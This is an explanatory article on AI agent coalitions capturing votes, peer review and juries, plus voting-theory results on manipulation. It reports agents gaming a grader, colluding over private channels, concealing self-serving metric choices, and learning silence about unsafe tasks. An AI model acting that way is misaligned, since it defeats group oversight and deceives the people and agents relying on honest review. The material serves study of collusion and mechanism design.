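# Coalitions of AI agents and the capture of votes, peer review and juries

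## What does it mean for a coalition to capture a vote or a review?

Votes, reviews and juries combine separate judgments into one decision. A coalition is a group of participants who coordinate their choices towards a shared aim. It captures a decision when it gains control of the outcome and uses it against the purpose of the procedure. For instance, any three members of a five-person jury that decides by majority can capture the verdict by agreeing on it before they hear the case. Parliaments, companies and scientific journals have long had to deal with capture. The problem now arises in software too, because programs have begun to vote on answers, review one another's work and punish one another for breaking rules.

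A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as running code, sending a message, casting a vote or filing a report. Many agents can run on the same model, differing only in their instructions, their tools, and what they have read and done so far.

### Where AI agents already decide together

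In the simplest arrangement, a panel, a developer puts one question to several agents and takes the most common answer, often after letting them discuss it. *Debate or Vote*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, separated the effects of discussion and voting on seven language benchmarks. Majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate. The paper explains this mathematically by modeling an agent's beliefs during debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Under that model, discussion changes the agents' beliefs but does not, on average, bring them closer to the truth. Since most of a panel's benefit comes from the vote, a coalition would want to control that step.

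Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven decision procedures while keeping the rest of the discussion the same. Lars Kaesberg's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), gives the thresholds for the consensus procedures.

| Procedure | What the agents do | Which answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Majority consensus | Discuss until enough of them agree | One that 50% accept |
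| Supermajority consensus | The same | One that 66% accept |
| Unanimity consensus | The same | One that all accept |
| Simple voting | Cast one vote each | The one with most votes |
| Ranked voting | Rank all the answers | The one with the best combined rank |
| Cumulative voting | Spread a fixed number of points over the answers | The one with most points |
| Approval voting | List every answer they find acceptable | The one on most lists |

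In tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2% compared with the other procedures, and consensus improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8%. Adding agents improved results, but adding rounds of discussion before a vote made them worse. The agents ran on Llama 3, which is now an old model. *L-MAD* (2026), a newer comparison on legal reasoning, found that the better procedure depends on the size of the model. Models with 30 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) generally did better with consensus. Models with 8 billion did significantly better with voting, because the pressure to agree often led them to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. With weak models, then, a consensus rule can let one early speaker decide the panel's answer, whereas in a vote that speaker would have only one ballot.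 Kaesberg and colleagues add that voting is open to manipulation, which scores on exam-style questions cannot reveal.

Agents also check each other's work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and valid. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a more formal process for a knowledge base that many agents maintain together, in which agents exchange structured arguments about a contribution and then vote on it, with votes from agents with better reputations counting for more.

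The most elaborate cases are simulated societies. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reserves the word "society" for agents that share rules about what they may do, what they can see, how disputes are settled and what happens after a violation. This excludes agents that merely meet on the open internet. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents harvest from a common resource and govern themselves by proposing laws, written as short computer programs, and voting on them. A law can fine an agent for taking too much, move resources from one agent to another, or remove an agent from the group. When resources were abundant, self-government raised the share of runs in which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared when there was too little to keep everyone alive. A majority in such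 a society has real power over the other members, so a coalition has a reason to seek one.

### The basic terms

Under a majority vote, the option with more than half of the votes wins. If three agents out of five answer "12" and two answer "15", the panel's answer is "12". People often use the same name for the looser rule in which the option with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. Under that rule, two agents out of five who give the same answer can win if the other three each give a different one.

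A quorum is the minimum participation, or the minimum number of yes votes, needed for a vote to be valid. In a club of 100 members with a quorum of 20, a meeting of 15 can't decide anything, but if 20 members turn up, a majority of 11 can make decisions that bind all 100.

In peer review, people judge work in their own field before a journal, conference or project accepts it. For example, three chemists might read a colleague's paper and advise the editor. Reviewers are often the author's rivals. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates this rivalry in a conference of 50 agents. Each agent is both an author and a reviewer in the same field, so every paper it scores competes with its own.

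Flagging means reporting another participant's work or conduct so that someone checks it, removes it or punishes whoever is responsible, as when a reader marks a forum post as spam. AI agents do this too. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter objected, warned their peers or filed reports.

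A jury is a small panel that decides a case, usually by majority. A forum might draw five members at random to rule on a flagged post, and three votes would decide it. Juries of agents exist so far in experiments. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reported on one in which a dishonest coalition of around half the agents could take over the juries.

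A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organisation, is a body whose members control its money and rules through votes on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The votes usually come from governance tokens, tradable coins that carry one vote each. If a DAO votes on whether to pay a programmer, someone with 300 coins has 300 votes. AI has a modest role in DAOs for now. In 2026, ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, expected that bots would sort and recommend proposals while people kept a veto.

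### Four sources of a bloc

A bloc is a set of votes cast the same way, whether or not the voters agreed to do so. The tally shows that the votes match but not why. They can match for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The votes may all come from one owner who poses as many voters by creating extra accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The obvious defence is to check who owns each account and count owners instead. With people this is tedious, but it is clear what to count because each person has one body. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems have no body and "can copy, split, merge, and swarm at will". They add that even today, what looks like a single agent is often many instances running on several models. A rule of "one agent, one vote" is therefore of little use until someone has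 decided what counts as one agent.

Agents can also buy votes. Every voter is then real and separate, so checking identities doesn't reveal the problem. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, studied simulated governments made up of agents. Their list of corrupt acts includes offering other agents a better share of resources in return for votes or lax oversight. The classic defense is the secret ballot, which keeps the buyer from confirming that the seller voted as agreed. Another defense is to penalize the payment itself.

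Separate owners may form a coalition without payments or false names, because they trade favours or want the same outcome. In a reviewer ring, for example, researchers secretly arrange to review one another's papers favourably. Secret ballots do little against such a ring and may even help hide it. It helps to stop members from choosing whom they judge, for example by assigning reviewers at random, and to audit their scores.

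The last source, similarity between copies of one model, has no close human parallel. Copies tend to think alike, so they may vote alike without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Training can produce the same uniformity in more serious matters. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) analyses agents that share one policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) and can each stop an unsafe task by reporting it. Such a team can learn to keep silent "without any agreement to conceal the task". Silence can persist through training even when the penalties for it are high enough to make reporting the best choice for everyone, and it stops being stable only when the penalties reach a multiple of that level. A ban on private messages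 would achieve nothing here because the agents send none, and no agent has broken a promise or taken a bribe. The remedy has to address the group's make-up, by mixing different models or by giving many copies less weight than the same number of independent voters.

### Capture and legitimate alliance

Alliances are normal and proper in most voting bodies. Members of a parliament join parties and vote together, and small shareholders pool their votes against a large one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, opens his essay *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) by arguing that coordination lets a people overthrow a king who would otherwise rule as a dictator. Coordination becomes a problem when part of a group coordinates in ways that harm the rest. But every winning majority disappoints somebody, so the losers' disappointment is not enough to show that a coalition has captured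 a vote.

One possible test looks at results. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for detecting collusion among AI agents, start from the task that the whole group is supposed to do and a score *F* for how well it does it. Two or more agents count as collusive if

*F*(normal operation) − *F*(coalition's choices) ≥ Δ

where Δ is a threshold above zero. The first term is the group's score when the agents follow the protocol without colluding. The second is its score when the coalition makes its own choices and the other agents' choices stay at a fixed baseline. If the group would normally score 100 and two agents who shirk bring it down to 80, the pair is collusive at any threshold up to 20.

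This works well where everybody has the same goal, as on a panel that has to answer a mathematics question. It fails where members may legitimately want different things. If some members of a DAO want to spend its money on software and others want to save it, the two sides would not agree on any score *F*. In such votes, we have to judge the coalition by its conduct, mainly by whether it used secrecy, false identities or payment, or breached a duty to judge on merit.

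False identities are the clearest case of capture, because they falsify the count. Paying for votes is nearly as clear a case in an election, where it replaces the voter's judgment with the buyer's. It is much less clear in a DAO, where anyone may openly buy coins that carry votes.

Secrecy matters because members who do not know about a coalition cannot organise against it, but it proves little on its own, since agents can also coordinate privately without planning against the group. Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents in a simulated classroom a private channel. One agent, with no instruction to collude, used it to say which poster task it had taken and to suggest that the two avoid duplicating work. In another run, where the prompt encouraged collusion, an agent used the channel to plan against the group, proposing that the pair keep nudging the others towards the posters so as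 to "stay clear of the heavy poster work".

Reviewers and jurors have a duty to judge on merit, while in most votes people may follow their own interest or their party's. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, a reviewer who belongs to a ring can give an ally's paper the top score instead of an honest one, at a 1% risk of an audit and a two-round suspension. Trading support for bills is a normal part of parliamentary politics, but trading scores defeats the purpose of peer review, even if the ring announces its pact in public.

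Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders, each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. In several runs with the Mythos 5 model, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. In one of these runs, an agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour its own language, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to "be seen as metric shopping". The others accepted the contest, lost, and gave way. A concealed aim had shaped the rule, although there were no false identities, payments or secret pacts. A negotiator might call this shrewd, but it would be misconduct in a referee, and the agents' orders did not make clear which role they had.

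### How far evidence about people carries over

Much of the evidence on capture comes from people, such as holders of governance tokens, academic reviewers and voters. This evidence is good for showing how a rule fails. If a rule lets 11 members out of 100 bind the rest when turnout is low, it does so whether the 11 are people or programs, and agents could find the same weaknesses that people have found.

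The record of human collusion is a poor guide to how often agents would try it. A human ring has to recruit members, trust them to keep quiet, and accept the risk to their careers. Agents, in Anthropic's account, enter a market with "no reputation to lose", and their owners can copy or repurpose them at will. Punishment may also work differently on agents. In the simulated town of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), sanctions did not change the behaviour of the sanctioned agents. The researchers deliberately chose a hard case, running all the agents on Grok models because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fines and suspensions will deter agents as they deter people.

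Other findings point towards less capture. More of the DeepMind agents reported their peers than cheated. Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often don't act on those plans. Small changes in wording can also affect behaviour. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agents' readiness to sacrifice a peer depended partly on a single sentence in their instructions. AI agents are unlikely to collude at a single rate. The rate will depend on the model, the instructions and the setting, and researchers will have to measure it again as these change.

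Not every experiment on agents tests whether they form coalitions unprompted. *When Reviews Gate Access* tells the members of its rings that they belong to an informal alliance of five, so it can only show what a ring does to a conference once it exists. To find out whether agents would form one themselves, researchers have to give them the opportunity to collude without suggesting it. Nakamura and colleagues did this by adding a private channel with no instruction to misuse it, and most of the models they tested then showed some tendency to collude.

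## Can any voting rule stop a group from gaining by voting insincerely?

The voting rule determines how colluding agents can gain from a vote. One way is to vote insincerely, which means reporting a ranking other than one's true one to get a better result. A rule is strategy-proof if no single voter can ever gain this way. It is group strategy-proof if no coalition can change its ballots so that every member prefers the new result.

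### Two options

Simple majority between two options is group strategy-proof, meaning that no coalition can gain by voting insincerely. Suppose nine agents vote sincerely on whether to accept a change to a program, and "accept" wins by 5 votes to 4. Only the four who prefer "reject" want a different result, and they already vote for it. If any of them switched, "accept" would win by more. The other five could change the result, but only to one they like less. The same reasoning works for any number of voters.

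The proof takes the voters' preferences as given, so it doesn't cover bribery, where a voter gains from the payment and not from the result. Apart from bribery, a coalition can't capture a yes-or-no vote by casting false ballots, so it has to change how many votes each side has, through new members, false accounts, bought tokens or low turnout. If there is a quorum, it can also stay away so that the vote is invalid.

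The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. Suppose a jury of three has to decide whether an agent broke a rule. The jurors vote separately on whether the agent copied a file and whether the rules forbade copying it, and the verdict is "guilty" if a majority votes yes on each question.

| Juror | Did it copy the file? | Was copying forbidden? | Juror's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Guilty |
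| Ben | Yes | No | Not guilty |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Not guilty |

A majority answers "yes" on each fact, so the verdict is "guilty", although two of the three jurors disagree with it. Ben can prevent this by falsely answering "no" to the first question. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that when a group judges three or more linked questions (here the two facts and the verdict), any rule that meets conditions many committees would insist on can let some member gain by answering falsely.

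### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With three or more options, the guarantee disappears even for a single question. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their theorem applies to any voting rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule picks exactly one winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance.
- Voters may hold and submit any ranking of the options.
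- At least three options can win, each for some combination of ballots.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose favourite among the options that can win always does.

For every such rule, there is at least one profile (a set of rankings, one for each voter) at which some voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

Dropping any one condition makes a strategy-proof rule possible. If one voter is a dictator, that voter has no reason to lie, and nobody else's ballot matters. If there are only two options, majority rule is strategy-proof. If chance is allowed, the group can draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, so a false first choice can only hurt the voter who submits it. But Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007) point out in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that a randomized strategy-proof rule has to be almost completely random.

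Restricting the voters' preferences also works. Suppose agents are setting a spending limit, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to its own ideal figure. If the rule picks the median of the figures they submit, an agent whose ideal is above the median can't raise the result by exaggerating, because a higher figure from that agent leaves the median unchanged. But Conitzer and colleagues note that a designer can't be sure the agents' preferences have this shape, and an agent whose preferences don't has no way to report them truthfully on its ballot.

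The theorem concerns single voters, but it applies to coalitions too, since a rule that one voter can manipulate is not group strategy-proof. When voters may have any ranking, it is also true that if a group can manipulate a rule, a single voter sometimes can too. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that where everybody receives the same outcome, as in an election, every strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof.

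Rules that produce a whole ranking, such as a list of papers in order of merit, have the same problem. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) covers rules that treat all voters equally and always place one option above another if every voter does. No such rule is strategy-proof when there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer search established the two smallest cases, and a conventional argument extended them to the other cases.

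### Why the theorem holds

The proof shows that any strategy-proof rule under which at least three options can win must have a dictator. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) explains that a rule under which every option can win is strategy-proof exactly when it has two simpler properties, monotonicity and unanimity.

Monotonicity means that if A wins, and a voter changes their ranking without moving any option from below A to above it, A still wins. A strategy-proof rule must be monotonic, because if B won after such a change, a voter could gain by voting insincerely. If the old ranking had B above A, a voter who sincerely held it would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ranking had A above B, then so does the new one, and a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

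Unanimity means that an option wins if every voter puts it first. This follows from monotonicity, because if A wins at some profile, it still wins after every voter moves it to the top of their ballot, however they rank the other options.

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) calls a group of voters decisive if an option wins whenever everyone in the group ranks it first. Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive, and the rest of the argument shrinks this group. Any decisive group with at least two members can be split into a Red part and a Blue part. Suppose that the voters rank three options as follows, with any other options at the bottom.

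| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | B | C |
| Blue | C | A | B |
| Everyone else | B | C | A |

B can't win, because all Red and Blue voters prefer A to B. If B did win, the Red and Blue voters could all move A to the top of their ballots, and by monotonicity B would still win. That is a contradiction, because a decisive group would have put A first. So the winner is A or C. If A wins, the Red voters have prevailed against everyone else, since all the others prefer C to A. If C wins, the Blue voters have prevailed against everyone else, since all the others prefer B to C.

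Applying monotonicity again shows that a group able to prevail alone on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Either Red or Blue is therefore decisive without the other. Splitting the decisive group and repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) makes a similar argument using "blocking coalitions", groups that can keep an option from winning. The argument depends on the circular pattern in the table, which requires at least three options.

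### Two small elections

The theorem guarantees that someone can gain by voting insincerely in at least one situation. It does not show whether the insincere vote does any damage, and two examples differ on this point.

Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Suppose nine agents have these rankings:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
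| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with 4 votes to B's 3 and C's 2. If C's two supporters vote insincerely for B, their second choice, B wins by 5 votes to 4, which they prefer to A winning. Their insincere votes elect the option that beats each of the others head to head, since five of the nine agents prefer B to A and seven prefer B to C. Under sincere voting, A wins because the five agents who prefer B to A split their votes between B and C.

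The Borda count gives an option points for its place on each ballot: with three options, 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for third. Suppose five agents have these rankings:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |

With sincere ballots, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the last two agents instead report B, C, A, ranking A below C even though they prefer A, then A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. This time three of the five agents prefer A to the winner.

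*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the effect on the whole group. It scores the winner by its true place in each voter's ranking and averages the scores. With three options the scores are 2, 1 and 0, as in the Borda count. The lie in the plurality election raises the average from 0.89 to 1.33, and the lie in the Borda election lowers it from 1.6 to 1.4. Insincere voting is therefore not always harmful, and it is not the same as capture. But even when it helps the group, it favours voters who know more about how others will vote.

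Each lie also needs two agents to work. If only one of the pair had lied, each election would have ended in a tie between A and B. A single election can therefore be safe from each voter acting alone and still be open to a coalition, although any rule that is safe from individuals at every profile is also safe from coalitions.

If the three A supporters in the Borda election also voted insincerely, by reporting A, C, B, then A would win with 6 points and C would get 5, even though every agent actually ranks C last. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the count in the 18th century, said it was "intended for only honest men".

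### Difficulty as a barrier

Since there are always false ballots that help the voter who casts them, some researchers hoped that voters would be unable to find them. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) first developed this idea in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, studying how the computation needed to find such a ballot grows with the size of the election for a voter who knows how everyone else will vote. A simple procedure that fills in the ballot from the top down quickly finds one, whenever it exists, under plurality, the Borda count and several other common rules.

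They then found a rule for which no quick procedure is known. It uses Copeland's method, which scores options by their wins and losses in head-to-head majority votes, and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents that each option has beaten. Chess federations use a similar tie-break. Under this rule, putting a favourite at the top of the ballot can also raise its rivals' scores, so a voter may have to consider a huge number of ballots to find one that works. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as thousands of well-studied puzzles for which nobody has found a method that stays fast on every large case.

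The proof needs an election with many options. Conitzer and colleagues found that the barrier disappears when there are few options and every vote counts equally. With equal votes, only the number of coalition members casting each kind of ballot matters, so a coalition of *n* voters facing *m* options has at most (*n* + 1)^(*m*!) different plans, where *m*! is the number of possible rankings. For a fixed number of options, this grows slowly enough with *n* for a computer to check every plan. For example, five voters and three options give 252 distinct plans.

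The problem can become hard again when votes carry unequal weight, because the coalition must decide which member casts which ballot. That can amount to dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete. Conitzer and colleagues worked out how many options there must be under each rule before the problem becomes hard for a coalition that knows all the other votes.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Hard to make an option win | Hard to make an option lose |
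|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Never | Never |
| Cup | Knockout of head-to-head votes, on a schedule announced in advance | Never | Never |
| Copeland | Best record of head-to-head wins and losses | From 4 options | Never |
| Maximin | Best result in its worst head-to-head vote | From 4 options | Never |
| Borda count | Most points for places | From 3 options | Never |
| Veto | Fewest last places | From 3 options | Never |
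| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the option with fewest first places | From 3 options | From 3 options |
| Plurality with runoff | Top two options go to a second count | From 3 options | From 3 options |

Most of these rules offer no barrier to a coalition that only wants to block something, and plurality, the most familiar rule, never offers one. Uncertainty about other people's ballots makes the rules harder to exploit. Conitzer and colleagues also proved that when votes have weights and a voter knows only the probabilities of those ballots, every rule in the table except plurality and the cup is hard for even an individual to exploit.

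They call NP-hardness "only a weak guarantee" because it means that some cases are hard, while many others may be easy. Small cases can be easy too. If 20 members with unequal votes each choose between two ballots, there are about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

### How often a lie pays

The hope survives if the hard cases are typical. To find out, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections can be manipulated often*, replaced the worst case with a random one. They considered elections with three options in which every ranking is equally likely for every voter, and asked how often a randomly chosen voter would gain by submitting a randomly chosen ballot. The expanded version, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, states the result as

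*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ ≥ *C*ε²

where *Mᵢ* is the probability that a random ballot profits voter *i*, and *C* is a constant. The number ε measures how far the rule is from being a dictatorship, as the share of profiles at which one would have to change the winner to turn it into one. This version applies to neutral rules, which treat all options alike. For other rules the paper proves a weaker bound with ε⁶, which also requires the rule to be far from having only two possible winners.

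In words, if a rule is far from a dictatorship, even a blind lie has a chance of success that doesn't vanish quickly as the electorate grows. But with three options there are only six rankings to try, so the search was never hard for a single voter. The challenge to the 1989 idea came from Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, who covered neutral rules with four or more options. For *n* voters and *q* options, they proved that at least a share

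ε² / (10⁴*n*³*q*³⁰)

of all profiles give some voter a profitable lie. It is often enough to shuffle four neighbouring options on one ballot at random. They concluded that computational difficulty "cannot hide manipulations completely". Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, then removed the condition that the rule be neutral. This matters for software, where rules often treat options differently. A search engine that combines several rankings in child-safe mode, for instance, will never let some pages win.

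These theorems are weaker than a title like *Elections can be manipulated often* suggests. Isaksson and colleagues also give a bound that is better when there are few options, but with ten voters, four options and ε = ½, it guarantees only about one vulnerable profile in 19 billion. The true share may be far higher, since these are lower bounds, and Mossel and Rácz write that theirs are not tight. The theorems show that the share shrinks no faster than polynomially, rather than exponentially, as the numbers of voters and options grow.

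Friedgut and colleagues gave reasons not to dismiss the barrier. Real votes are not uniformly random, and perhaps only a few voters in each election can find a useful lie. Under plurality with *n* voters, the share of profiles in which a single voter can gain is at most of the order of 1/√*n*, so making the electorate a hundred times larger cuts that limit to roughly a tenth. An individual's lie rarely matters in a large electorate, so the practical question is how many votes a coalition needs.

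### Voters that compute well

Conitzer and colleagues expected insincere voting to be a bigger problem among software agents than among people. An expert can write a good voting strategy once and copy it to any number of agents. Agents also have more computing power to search for insincere votes that would benefit them, and they tend to vote in more anonymous settings, where shame doesn't discourage lying.

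The difficulty of finding an insincere vote that helps does not protect the panels of AI agents in use today, which are small and give each member one vote. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, and an agent that can run code and knows the other ballots can test every ranking almost instantly, even if it reasons poorly about the voting rule.

A group has to know something about the other votes to gain by voting insincerely, and a lack of that information is a better barrier than the difficulty of working out how to vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 small neural networks to vote for their own advantage in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Given only partial information, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head vote, the networks easily learned to exploit the Borda count.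 Instant runoff resisted them well, although a voter with full information could exploit it quite profitably.

The rules most resistant to manipulation overall were Minimax (called maximin in the table) and Split Cycle, a newer method also based on head-to-head votes. In one of the three models that generated the voters' preferences, even the best networks could not gain by voting insincerely under either rule. In the other two models, the networks learned to exploit Nanson's method, which is NP-hard to exploit when the number of candidates can grow. The proof of worst-case hardness therefore gave little protection in committee-sized elections. Holliday and colleagues trained only single voters and left coalitions, which can pool what their members know, to later work.

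Even a voter who can find a profitable lie may not tell it. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* notes that the choice depends partly on whether the voter cares about being truthful as well as about the result. There are few measurements of either the ability or the inclination in language models. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study of how often such models spot a profitable false ballot when they can see everyone else's. They designed a test with 600 five-voter elections, half of which offer a profitable lie. So far they have published only baselines for comparison. Where a profitable lie exists, a random ballot is profitable 22% of the time. One version of the test asks for a sincere vote and another asks for the best achievable winner, to separate what a model can do from what it does when asked to be honest.

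The closest evidence on behaviour comes from matching, where a rule assigns participants to places according to their stated preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents under the Boston mechanism, which fills each place first from the participants who listed it first. Participants who honestly put a popular place first and miss out may then find their next choices already full. Agents that could see everyone's preferences often misreported their own, and doing so tended to get them better matches at other agents' expense. Under EADA, a more complex rule, few of the agents that misreported gained by it. The experiment could not determine whether they had misunderstood the rule or had reasoned their way to a misreport that didn't help them.

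## How many votes does a coalition need?

A coalition needs more than half of the votes to be certain of winning a majority vote. It can often win with far fewer, because the other voters rarely all oppose it. When they disagree, most of their votes cancel out, and a small group that votes together can decide the result.

### Small blocs in a divided assembly

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the basic calculation in 1946. It assumes that the members of a bloc always vote the same way, while every other member votes as if tossing a fair coin. In an assembly of *n* members with a bloc of *b*, the other *n* − *b* members split evenly on average, but chance usually puts one side ahead, typically by about √(*n* − *b*) votes (the standard deviation of the margin). A bloc twice that size wins about 98% of the time. That is about 18 members in an assembly of 101, and about 2,000,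 or 0.2%, in an assembly of a million.

Suppose 101 AI agents vote on a proposal and a bloc of 20 supports it. A majority is 51, so the bloc needs 31 votes from the other 81 agents. Its chances depend on how those agents lean.

| How the other 81 agents vote | Votes the bloc can expect from them | Chance that the bloc wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 40.5 | About 99% |
| Each opposes the bloc with probability 0.6 | 32.4 | About 67% |
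| Each opposes the bloc with probability 0.8 | 16.2 | Under 0.1% |

Small blocs can therefore decide a question only when the other voters are closely divided. When the others lean against a bloc, it needs a fixed share of the assembly, rather than a number of votes that grows with the square root of the assembly's size. If each of them opposes it with probability 0.6, the bloc needs about 17% of the members for an even chance of winning, however large the assembly is. At 0.8 it needs about 38%. Even a mild common opinion thus protects a large electorate from very small blocs. In an assembly of 10,001, a bloc of 200 wins about 98% of votes if the others toss coins. If each of the others opposes it with probability 0.6, it has to overcome a margin of about 1,960 votes and almost never wins.

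A bloc's success rate overstates its influence, since even a voter whose ballot never matters is on the winning side half the time. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain how Penrose removed this element of luck. If *r* is the proportion of votes that end the way a voter wanted, Penrose's measure of that voter's power is

ψ = 2*r* − 1

Suppose 101 agents vote between two options, and those outside the bloc choose independently at random. A single agent is on the winning side in about 54% of votes but could reverse the outcome of only about 8% by switching sides. A bloc of 10 that votes together could reverse about 70%, and a bloc of 20 about 97%.

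Felsenthal and Machover use the coin tosses to isolate the influence that comes from the rule itself, before anyone knows the voters' opinions. The tosses are not a forecast of how people or agents will vote. On a real question, the other votes may be lopsided. They may also be correlated, especially among agents that run on the same model.

### Coalitions that vote insincerely

A similar square root applies when a coalition submits false rankings of three or more options. In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) studied scoring rules, which are point-based rules such as plurality and the Borda count. They asked when a coalition could change the winner, assuming it knows everyone else's ballots.

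Each coalition member can offset only a limited number of points. Under the Borda count with three options, a coalition of 10 can overcome a lead of at most 20 points among the other voters. If those *N* voters choose independently, the lead is usually on the order of √*N* or larger. A coalition much smaller than √*N* can therefore almost never change the result in a large electorate.

For a coalition much larger than √*N* but a tiny share of the electorate, the result depends on whether there is a clear favourite. Here Procaccia and Rosenschein assumed that all the other voters draw their rankings from the same probability distribution. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always choose which of them wins, but if one option has a higher expected score than all the rest, the coalition almost always fails, just as Penrose's small blocs fail on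 clear questions.

In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, Xia and Conitzer (2008) extended the threshold to a family of voting rules that includes nearly every one in common use. If the coalition grows no faster than *n*^*p*, with *p* below ½, the probability that it can exploit a random election is at most of the order of *n*^(*p* − ½). With *p* = ¼, for example, making the electorate 10,000 times larger cuts this limit to a tenth. If the coalition grows as *n*^*p* with *p* above ½, the probability that it can elect any option it likes approaches 1 very quickly.

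Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied the gap between these cases, where the coalition has *c*√*n* members for some fixed number *c*. As *c* increases, the coalition's chance of being able to elect any option rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with no sudden jump. They made four assumptions:

- The number of options stays the same as the electorate grows.
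- The rule treats all voters alike.
- Voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, which gives every ranking at least some minimum probability.
- Every option has at least some minimum chance of winning.

The last assumption rules out clear favourites, so the theorem applies only to open contests. It also offers little guidance for small groups. With three options, uniformly random ballots and a 90% chance of success, a coalition of about 386√*n* is guaranteed to be large enough, but this is smaller than the electorate only if there are more than about 149,000 voters. Simulations suggest that far fewer members will do. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) found that under this rule, which is instant runoff when there is one winner, a coalition of about √*n* voting in unison could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half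 the time.

In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2022) calculated how a coalition's influence grows with its size. Under many common rules, the chance that some coalition of *B* voters out of *n* can gain by voting insincerely is of the order of *B*/√*n*. The chance levels off once *B* reaches about √*n*. Making the last-placed option win is harder. With three options, under scoring rules other than veto, the chance is of the order of (*B*/√*n*)². For a coalition a tenth the size of √*n*, the chance is therefore roughly 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, ignoring constant factors.

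Real ballots are not uniformly random, so Xia's model lets an imaginary adversary choose the probability distribution of each voter's ballot from a permitted set. The square-root result describes the worst case among these choices. If the adversary may also alter a fixed share of the ballots, however small, the chance of a successful coalition no longer falls as the electorate grows.

These results matter mainly for large electorates. In a panel of five agents, √*n* is about 2.2, not much less than the three votes needed for a majority. Among 10,000 voters, √*n* is 100, while a majority takes 5,001 votes.

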